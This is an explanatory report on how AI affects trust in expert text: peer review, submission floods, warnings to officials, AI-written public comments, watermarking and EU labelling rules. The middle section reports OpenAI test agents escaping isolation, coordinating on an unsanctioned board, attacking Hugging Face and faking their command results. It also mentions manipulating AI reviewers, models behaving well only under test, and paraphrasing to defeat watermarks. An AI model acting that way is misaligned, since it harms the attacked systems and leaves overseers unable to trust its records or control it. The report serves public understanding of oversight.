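AI might also help reviewers do better work. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, an AI tool sent some reviewers feedback on their reviews. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which reviews had received feedback found them more informative. This is good evidence that feedback can make reviews more useful to authors, but not that it improves decisions about which papers to accept.

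Reviewers were less impressed. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a follow-up survey of 51 of them, who rated the feedback's usefulness at an average of 4.24 on a seven-point scale, barely above neutral. Some of the feedback struck 27.5% of them as inappropriate. They still saw the reviews as their own responsibility.

AI can also help authors before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of ICML authors about the tool. Of the respondents with theoretical results, 35% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments because of its feedback. Google staff helped write the announcement, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to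 answer.

The AI conference AAAI went further in 2026 and provided full AI reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found that participants considered the AI reviews useful. Reviewers said these raised points that a human would have struggled to catch, but missed others that a human would probably have noticed. Baumann and colleagues add that people preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to focus on minor problems and contain technical errors.

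Baumann and colleagues argue that AI should not write reviews, partly because AI reviewers agree with one another too much. They had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers, and the systems' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. By Goldman's test, a second AI review adds little if it would have agreed with the first whether or not the first was right. One model wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no common phrase in the human reviews appeared for more than 1% of them.

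They also tested how easily authors could manipulate AI reviewers. They gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked for a rewrite. The new version scored 0.45 points higher on average, although only the style had changed, not the science. Style can sway human reviewers too, but authors usually can't test drafts on them before submitting. If a conference uses a publicly available model, authors can keep rewriting until the model gives the paper a high score.

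The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Most of the favourable evidence concerns AI that helps a human reviewer or adds to human reviews, whereas Baumann and colleagues object to AI that writes reviews itself. Journals and conferences are mostly trying AI reviews that add to human ones. In July 2026, TMLR began giving each submission one AI review, limited to whether the work is sound, alongside the usual human reviews. Human reviewers may still defer to the AI. One ICML reviewer admitted to having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

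### Trust among researchers and the public

Most surveys measure researchers' opinions of AI in peer review. These opinions don't show whether researchers trust peer review, since someone can dislike AI-written reviews and still believe what journals publish.

In August 2025, IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, surveyed people who had recently written or reviewed for its journals. Research Information's *More researchers “warming to AI’s potential in peer review”* reports that 41% expected generative AI to have a positive effect on peer review, up 12 points in a year, while 37% expected a negative one. 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write the report on a paper of theirs. But IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* reports that only 348 of the 30,570 people invited took part, so the change may partly reflect who replied.

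In an interview with InPublishing, IOP staff saw a contradiction in these answers, because 32% of respondents had themselves used AI in reviewing. But only 2% had let AI write a review for them, so most of the 57% were objecting to something they hadn't done.

Shen and Wang cite a survey of 1,600 academics, reported in *Nature*, in which more than half had used AI while reviewing. This figure measures AI use rather than trust, so the respondents may have trusted peer review as much as before.

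Machine-learning researchers are divided over AI-generated reviews. In the ICML survey, 54% supported some form of trial in which clearly labelled AI reviews would supplement human ones, and 30% opposed using fully automated reviews. In an earlier survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 56% opposed official AI-generated reviews. The wording may explain the difference, since a trial is easier to accept than a permanent change. ICML respondents were also unusually committed reviewers. Of the reviewers who answered, 41% said they had won the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers.

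No survey or experiment seems to have measured the public's trust in AI-assisted peer review. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) predicts that people may lose confidence in public research funding if AI replaces the experts who assess grant proposals. The nearest evidence is the British survey in which at least a third of people said they would trust science less if researchers used generative AI. But that survey was about using AI to do research, and people might welcome an AI check that catches errors before publication.

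Reviews may therefore have become worse while public trust has stayed the same. In O'Neill's terms, that would be misplaced trust. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) raises a similar worry, that reviewing could lose its expertise without anyone noticing until trust has disappeared. Anonymous reviewing makes this more likely, because readers can't see who assessed a paper or how.

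### More papers than reviewers can read

AI could weaken peer review by making papers easier to write, even if no reviewer used it. ICLR received about 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In May 2026, 38% of the about 17,000 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language-technology papers, came from authors with no available publication record, and some were spam, according to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026).

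A flood of weak papers makes acceptance less informative even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose that reviewers accept 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones, and that a share s of submissions is sound. Then

P(an accepted paper is sound) = 0.8s / [0.8s + 0.2(1 − s)].

Suppose reviewers accept 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. If half of all submissions are sound, 80% of accepted papers will be sound. If weak submissions multiply until only a quarter are sound, that figure falls to 57%. If reviewers are then so rushed that they accept 30% of unsound papers, it falls to 47%. These numbers are invented, and many conferences limit how many papers they accept, which would change the result. But the example shows why outsiders can't judge how reliable peer-reviewed papers are from the quality of the reviewers alone, without also knowing what share of submissions were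 sound.

Some evidence suggests that editors can still filter out weak papers. *AI in Peer Review*, by Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, summarises a study by the editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal where submissions had risen by 42%. The editors invited revisions of only 3.2% of the papers that a detector classified as more than 70% AI-written. They made their decisions independently of the detector, so they were apparently responding to the papers' quality.

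Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post most of their papers before peer review on arXiv, an online archive where volunteer moderators screen submissions without reviewing them fully. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and staff and moderators had to deal with almost 9,000 support requests. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a "stopgap" while the archive improves its moderation.

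The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large groups can get around the limit by taking turns submitting papers, because it applies only to the submitting author.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time that volunteer moderators can spare. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a productive researcher can lose half their monthly allowance to a moderator's mistake. The limit applies equally to that researcher and to someone who submits two worthless papers a month. Other rules target careless work more directly. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension from the archive.

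ACL Rolling Review has instead tied the number of papers it reviews to the number of reviewers it can find. Since October, each submission has had to come with someone qualified to review other papers or manage their review. Submissions without such a person enter a lottery for any spare places. This protects reviewers' time but could shut out newcomers, who may not know anyone qualified, so the organisers plan to train people through mentoring.

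STOC has the most ambitious response. Its organisers worry that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding the solution or why the problem matters. Even if a computer confirms that a proof is correct, its author may be unable to explain it or answer questions at the conference. For 2027, the organisers limit each author to five submissions and publish every submission with its authors' names. They expect publication to discourage half-finished work, and it also lets reviewers give papers to AI tools without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use.

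Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

A small trial suggests that questioning authors can expose a lack of understanding. An editor at TMLR chose ten papers that were heading for rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. Because these papers already looked bad, the trial can't show how often people who submit more convincing papers would fail. A recorded talk is an easier test than a live conversation, because an author can rehearse a script and nobody can ask a follow-up question.

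In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), computer scientist Lance Fortnow largely supports the rules but fears that the videos could hurt authors who aren't native English speakers. Publishing names could also encourage reviewers to rely on reputation, making it harder for an unknown author with a good result to get a fair hearing.

The rules didn't prevent a surge in submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the previous two years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new policies. Its public list shows 1,665. The conference plans to tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos help reviewers reject the right papers.

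## Would distrust of experts make advanced AI harder to oversee?

Peer review deals with work that its authors want others to read. A company has less reason to publicise a fault in its own AI system, and its staff are usually the first to know about one. Before outsiders can get it corrected, several people in turn must believe someone else's report of it.

### From a fault to its correction

| Step | Whose word it depends on | What researchers have measured |
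|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | Company staff, or people the system has harmed | Nothing directly |
| Outside experts confirm it | The company, which supplies the records, and the experts who read them | Nothing directly |
| Journalists report it | The experts and the company | Trust in news after warnings about AI |
| Officials and voters believe it | Journalists and experts | Opinions of AI scientists and AI companies |
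| A rule or order follows | Advisers, and members of the public who write in | Support for regulation, and legislators' replies to AI-written letters |

No known study has followed a warning through all these steps, or tested whether the spread of AI text makes officials less likely to believe a warning about AI. The claim that the spread of AI text weakens oversight is therefore a conjecture, though there is evidence for parts of it.

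A single finding can depend on many people's word, as a case from the summer of 2026 shows. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

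A reader who accepts these numbers trusts the three investigators, who in turn had to trust OpenAI. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Each transcript was extremely long, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the evidence by faking the results of some of their own commands, though only on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

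OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the cases they point out. Greenblatt (2026) lists the questions that the agreement with OpenAI did not cover, including how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone and whether the planned fixes were adequate. On these questions, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI and the advisers it engaged. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security company CrowdStrike as one of these advisers.

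A layperson can't check the transcripts, but can look for conflicts of interest, as Goldman recommends. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers can allow for this pressure only because the investigators disclosed it.

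The EU's AI Act gives experts a more direct way to warn officials. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and require changes. Officials know who sits on the panel, so they don't have to wonder whether an alert is genuine, and they can act before any newspaper reports the problem. But the law doesn't oblige them to act on an alert. The panel also needs evidence to send one, and that evidence may again come from the company or its staff.

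### Insiders who resign

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 brought warnings from inside AI companies. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and wrote on X that neither company "is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an unusual reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than humans.

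In October David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that the company learns by trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

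The spread of AI text should do little harm to testimony like this. Coxon and Robinson gave their names, and the replies from Hubinger and OpenAI confirmed that the warnings were genuine. Robinson also gave a radio interview (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Although anyone can generate a resignation letter, few people would give up a job at a leading AI company over a danger they didn't believe in, which makes resigning a signal of the kind Spence described.

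A costly signal shows that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. Hubinger's agreement adds some support, because he still works at Anthropic and has an interest in defending it. But he and Coxon worked at the same company and may have learned to worry from the same colleagues, in which case their agreement counts for less under Goldman's test. Their warnings were also general, and a regulator can't order a company to fix a broken culture the way it could order it to withdraw a particular model.

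Staff who know of a specific fault may prefer to stay anonymous. Bot Mutiny notes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over an alleged leak of sensitive information. Such reports give other employees a reason to hide their names. But an anonymous memo is much easier to fabricate than a public resignation, so if officials begin to suspect every document they receive, they would probably dismiss anonymous warnings first.

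### What the public thinks of these witnesses

No known poll has asked about METR, Coxon or Robinson by name. The most detailed evidence concerns scientists who work on AI. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked nationally representative samples of American adults to rate different kinds of scientists on 13 items. The table gives some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is always more favourable. The last row shows the gap between liberals and conservatives on the overall score.

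| Item | AI scientists, Feb 2025 | Scientists in general, Feb 2025 | Climate scientists, Nov 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

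Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating of AI scientists to a belief that their work has unintended consequences, which is part of a factor they call prudence. AI scientists' lowest score was on that item, but scientists in general also scored fairly badly on it. The gap between the two groups was widest on trustworthiness, at 0.59 points, and was only 0.11 on cutting corners. People's doubts about AI scientists therefore seem to go well beyond prudence.

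These doubts are much less partisan than doubts about other scientists. Political ideology explained 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. People initially trust a warning about AI less than a warning about the climate, but their distrust is less likely to split along party lines.

The scores can't show whether AI text caused any of the distrust. AI scientists' trustworthiness score only fell from 2.99 to 2.97 between February 2024 and February 2025, while AI text was spreading quickly. The questions also didn't distinguish people who build AI from people who test it. Someone who thinks AI's builders cause unintended harm might therefore trust an outside evaluator more.

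Polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that people do make this distinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to choose the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%, while AI companies got 21%. But just over half of respondents did not choose independent experts, and 17% trusted none of the groups listed.

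### When doubt stops a justified warning

A calculation shows how suspicion could affect an official's decision. Suppose that an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model has a serious hazard. A genuine evaluator warns in 80% of hazardous cases and 10% of safe ones. After a warning,

P(hazard | warning) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%.

Now suppose the official believes that half of the people who present themselves as evaluators are fabricated, and that a fabricated evaluator warns half the time whether or not there is a hazard. A warning then has a 65% chance of arriving if the model is hazardous and a 30% chance if it is safe, so

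P(hazard | warning) = (0.1 × 0.65) / (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 19%.

An official who acts when the chance of a hazard reaches 30% would act in the first case but not in the second, even if the same genuine evaluator gave the warning. The chance falls steeply because fabricated evaluators raise so many false alarms that about three-quarters of all warnings would come from them. The official would stop acting on warnings once they believed that more than about 22% of evaluators were fabricated.

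The first result applies to METR, because no official would suspect METR of being fabricated. The second result is closer to the case of an unknown researcher who emails a regulator. Two warnings from doubted sources would raise the chance of a hazard to 34%, but only if they were truly independent. The same omission could mislead two evaluators who rely on records from the same company.

Doubt also makes an evaluator's silence less reassuring. If a trusted evaluator examines the model and gives no warning, the chance of a serious hazard falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the official has the same doubts as before, it falls only to 5.3%. A more cautious official, who delays any model with more than a 5% chance of a serious hazard, would approve the model in the first case and delay it in the second.

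Distrust pushes officials towards what they would have done without an evaluator. An official who needs convincing before acting does too little, while one who needs convincing before approving a model may delay safe ones. Distrust can therefore weaken oversight or make it stricter, depending on what happens when nobody believes the experts.

### The case that oversight weakens

In most countries, companies can release AI models unless someone gives the government a reason to intervene, so officials usually have to be convinced before they act. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) makes the broader argument that people must act together quickly in a crisis, which is hard if they can't agree on whom to believe. It uses "epistemic security" to mean protecting the processes by which a society produces, shares and judges information.

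People may have especially little time to act on a warning about AI. The agents' attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and was winding down the next day. Waiting for a second, independent warning is sensible when people doubt the first, but the damage might be done before it arrives.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is firm may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait, they may act too late. Early evidence about a new hazard consists largely of expert judgement, so officials who discount that judgement will tend to wait.

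Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two types of AI existential risk*, distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from one that builds up through many smaller harms. In the second kind, manipulation, insecurity, loss of trust and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Distrust of experts might add to this danger without being noticed, because an official who ignores warnings makes no visible mistake in a year with no serious hazard.

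*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another slow route. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and voters. As AI takes over more work, institutions could need people less and respond to them less, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Human experts are among those who could notice this drift and warn about it. If the public had stopped listening to them, the drift would be harder to reverse.

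This last argument has the weakest link to distrust. People could lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe even if they trusted experts completely, or because they trusted AI too readily. All four works are mainly about what could happen. They give reasons to expect that a society with less trust in experts would correct its mistakes more slowly, but they don't measure how much more slowly or show whether AI text has reduced that trust.

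An AI company could also dismiss a leaked memo as a fabrication. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians gained some support from such denials when the evidence against them was text. Denials might help AI companies less, since most people already distrust their leaders, but would be hard to disprove if the leaker stayed anonymous. No experiment seems to have tested whether such denials work for AI companies.

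### The case that distrust can strengthen oversight

Distrust can also make people want rules. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) found in *Regulation and Distrust* that governments regulate more in countries where people trust one another less. In their model, distrust creates demand for regulation, even among people who know their government is corrupt. If the same applies to AI, people who believe neither the companies nor the experts might demand stricter limits on both.

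Survey evidence on AI is mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans. People who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support restrictions such as slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI, but so were people who trusted the government more. The finding on government trust is roughly the opposite of what Aghion and colleagues' model predicts.

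Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that neither kind of trust was significantly related to support for regulating AI. Support was strongest among people who saw AI as a high risk and those who knew more about it. However, the analysis compared people with similar views of the risk, which could hide part of the effect of distrust. Distrust of AI companies may lead people to see AI as risky and therefore to support regulation.

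Because perceived risk is important, distrust of experts could either raise or lower support for AI rules. People may see AI as riskier and want more rules if they stop believing experts' reassurances, or see it as safer and want fewer if they stop believing experts' warnings. None of these studies measured trust in independent experts, so they can't show which effect is larger.

In October 2026, 76% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults. The Quinnipiac poll found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. *Ahead of the Midterms* describes distrust of big technology companies as a key predictor of wanting regulation, but the survey's question about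 trust concerned data centres, and the published summary doesn't give the strength of the relationship.

Limited evidence suggests that Americans can want AI regulation without trusting the government to carry it out. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that in February Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet in the Southern California survey, 86% of Democrats thought the government was doing too little, compared with 68% of Republicans. This fits Aghion and colleagues' model, but Democrats may just distrust a Republican administration and hope a later one will make rules.

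Visible incidents can also persuade people without much help from experts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, mentions that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier that week. Officials had begun to act before METR published its findings. OpenAI had admitted that an attack had happened, so they didn't need an evaluator to convince them.

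In the earlier calculation, an incident like this would raise the official's estimate of the chance of a hazard before any warning arrived. If the estimate rose from 10% to 17%, even a warning from a doubted source would then bring it just above 30%, and the official would act. So a few undeniable failures could make up for a good deal of distrust.

Public attention rose after the incidents of 2026 as well. In December 2025, 7% of Americans named AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. Navigator Research found that the share had grown to 11% by August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Support for more regulation rose from 60% to 66% over the same period. The break-in, the resignations and the approaching midterm elections all came in the same few months, so the polls can't separate their effects.

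People's general opinion of AI didn't worsen in the same way. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The March figure was 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Favourable views rose from 42% to 46% between September and October, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). The warnings seem to have made AI a more important political issue without turning people against it.

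These results are good evidence that AI text has not already made the public stop listening to warnings about AI. They are weaker evidence about hazards for which the public depends most on experts. A break-in at another organisation, such as Hugging Face, leaves traces there as well as at the company responsible. A model that had learned to behave well only during tests might leave no such traces, and the public would have little evidence except the word of the few people able to detect the problem.

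Public support for rules also isn't enough to get a particular fault corrected. Voters can support strict safety standards without knowing how AI works, but someone still has to decide what the standards should test and whether a model has passed. If voters can't tell good advice from bad, they may support a useless rule as readily as a useful one. In the terms used earlier for spotting fakes, distrust of AI companies could shift voters' response bias towards regulation without improving their discrimination between useful and useless rules.

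For now, disbelief in warnings about AI doesn't seem to be what is holding back rules in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, but 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. AI also ranked far below the cost of living, which 61% of Navigator's respondents named as a priority. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good education and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. If politicians resemble that group, voters could believe the warnings and still not get the rules they want.

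### AI-written letters to officials

Officials also learn what the public thinks from letters and formal comments on proposed rules. AI can write these in the names of people who don't exist or never agreed to send them, so a small group can look like a mass movement if officials think the letters are real. But if officials grow suspicious of all letters, real members of the public lose a way to be heard.

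The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested the first possibility in a 2020 field experiment, which they describe for Brookings. Students wrote left- and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control, health care and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, to write similar letters, and sent both kinds to American state legislators. Response rates differed by only about two percentage points overall, and on three of the six issues there was no difference. This suggests that legislators and their staff mostly didn't tell the AI-written letters from the students' letters.

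A reply doesn't show that a letter changed anyone's mind, since an office can send a standard answer to a view it will ignore. The experiment also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators would have suspected that AI had written a letter. Current models write far better than GPT-3, but legislators now have more reason for suspicion. If they have become warier, they may reply less often to human and AI letters alike, which the two-point difference between the response rates can't show. To detect such a decline, researchers would have to compare today's response rate for human letters with the rate in 2020.

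A case in California shows how hard it is to establish after the fact what happened. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against proposed clean-air rules for heating. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A Los Angeles Times investigation, as recounted by Canary Media, found that a consultant with industry ties had hired an advocacy software firm, CiviClick, to deliver a large volume of emails.

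The district became suspicious after examining the emails' language and metadata, and contacted about 175 of the apparent senders to ask whether they had written them. Only five answered, and three said they hadn't, according to Planning Magazine. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised comments could be from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because someone surprised to learn of an email in their name has more reason to reply. The district told Government Technology that it had too few responses to draw a definite conclusion.

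Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) is more definite, describing more than 20,000 comments as AI-generated. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, published a letter in which 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate this campaign and a similar one. Nobody has shown that the comments changed the result, though two members switching sides would have reversed it.

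People faked public comments on a large scale before language models could write them. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal American net neutrality rules were fake. AI mainly changes this by wording each comment differently, so officials can no longer find fakes by looking for identical text.

American federal agencies are supposed to weigh the reasons in public comments instead of counting them like votes. An agency that does this is less easily swayed by 20,000 emails making the same argument, but it still has to find the useful comments among them. If it skips emails that look suspicious, it could miss one from an engineer who has noticed a fault in an AI system but writes without the backing of a well-known institution.

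## Can records, identity checks or AI tools replace trust in a text?

An official who can't tell an engineer's genuine email from a fabricated one could rely on something other than the text. A record could show where the email came from, a credential could show that a real person sent it, and someone else could check the engineer's data for the fault. The official could also ask an AI tool whether the claim is plausible. Most of these are harder to fake than good prose, but they don't prove everything the official needs to know.

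### Signed files and watermarks

Provenance is a checkable record of who made a text and how. A digital signature provides part of that record. The author's software computes a short code from the file and combines it with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. If someone changes a single comma, the check fails. A valid signature on a toxicology report shows that whoever holds the toxicologist's key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show who wrote the report, because people can sign text that a chatbot produced. A reader who copies a paragraph into an email also loses the signature, because it applies only to the whole file.

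A watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, describe the design that much later work builds on. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate a score. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small bonus to the green tokens' scores, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would. Someone with the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the chance that an unmarked text of n tokens contains at least g green ones is

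P(X ≥ g), where X ~ Binomial(n, γ).

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, and fewer than one in 100,000 such texts will contain 131 or more. If the watermark raises the green share to 75%, the text will contain about 150, and the detector will almost always flag it. Luan and colleagues' own version caught 99.4% of watermarked texts of this length and wrongly flagged six in a million unmarked texts. Watermarks needn't make the writing worse. According to Nature Asia, Google found no loss of quality when it tested one mode of its SynthID-Text watermark on about 20 million chatbot answers.

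Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because a token's colour depends on the tokens before it, so replacing one word can also change the colours of the next few. If rewriting leaves half of the 200 tokens with their original colours and makes the rest random, the expected number of green tokens falls from 150 to 125, and only about one text in five still reaches 131. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that when a small language model reworded texts carrying a different watermark, detection fell to 35% for text from one model and 57% for text from another, although the rewording largely preserved the meaning.

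A text that passes the check may therefore still be AI-written. Suppose half of a newspaper's guest columns come from watermarked models and the contributors had them reworded. At those detection rates, a column that passes has a 30% to 40% chance of being AI-written. Contributors can also avoid the watermark by running an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on their own computers.

A positive result isn't conclusive either. Luan and colleagues showed that someone who can query a detector repeatedly can assemble a text that tests positive without knowing the key. In principle, someone could try to discredit a report by circulating a version that tests as AI-written.

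A newspaper that wants to know whether an AI company's model wrote a leaked memo might also have to upload the memo to that company. Luan and colleagues designed their system for organisations that want to check sensitive documents without revealing them. The newspaper would send the tokens in disguised form. The company would run its secret-key calculation on them without seeing the text, then return the still-disguised results with a proof that it had used the key it committed to in advance. The newspaper would remove the disguise, work out the colours and count the green tokens itself. The company could refuse to answer, but it couldn't get a false answer accepted. Even a correct answer would be little evidence of whether the memo is true, because an employee might have used AI to hide their writing style.

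### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some of these records. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers of AI systems new to the EU market since 2 August 2026 | The day the system goes on the market |
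| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers of AI systems already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | People and organisations that use AI professionally | 2 August 2026 |

Companies can show that they comply with the marking duty by following a voluntary code of practice. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a signed record inside files that can hold one, such as PDFs, and in most cases an invisible watermark. Plain text can't hold such a record, so it carries only the watermark, and texts under 200 tokens are exempt from that too. Under the code, watermarks should withstand paraphrasing. The tests above suggest this is difficult, though the law requires only what is technically feasible.

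By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list, but the law applies to any company that offers an AI system in the EU, whether or not it signs.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the duty to add these marks covers how content was made, but not who made it. To protect privacy, companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose.

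The labelling duty covers published text on subjects such as politics, public health and science. It has a large exception for text that a human has reviewed or an editor controls, provided someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Under the non-binding guidelines, reviewers need relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. Academic peer review counts, but a spell-check or a review by another AI system doesn't. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to change the substance after the review. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

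Because of this exception, a missing label can mean that a human wrote the text, that AI wrote it and someone checked it and answers for it, or that the publisher broke the law. For expert text, knowing that someone answers for it may be more useful than knowing whether AI helped. The exception also spares careful experts the disclosure penalty. But readers can't see the review, and a publisher who fears that penalty has a reason to call a quick skim a review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but an authority would first have to show that the review was inadequate.

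Much expert writing falls outside the duty. The guidelines exclude a consultant's advice to a client, private correspondence and a chatbot's answer to a single user. Mass AI-written emails to a European regulator, like those alleged in California, would probably be exempt too.

### Proof of who is speaking

Publishers can check who an author is by calling the hospital or university where the author claims to work. A verified name lets readers look up the author's career and past claims, and gives the author a reputation to lose. Even a basic check would probably have exposed Margaux Blanchard and the Iranian operators' seven invented journalists. It might not have exposed the Russian operators' research centre, whose local staff were real people.

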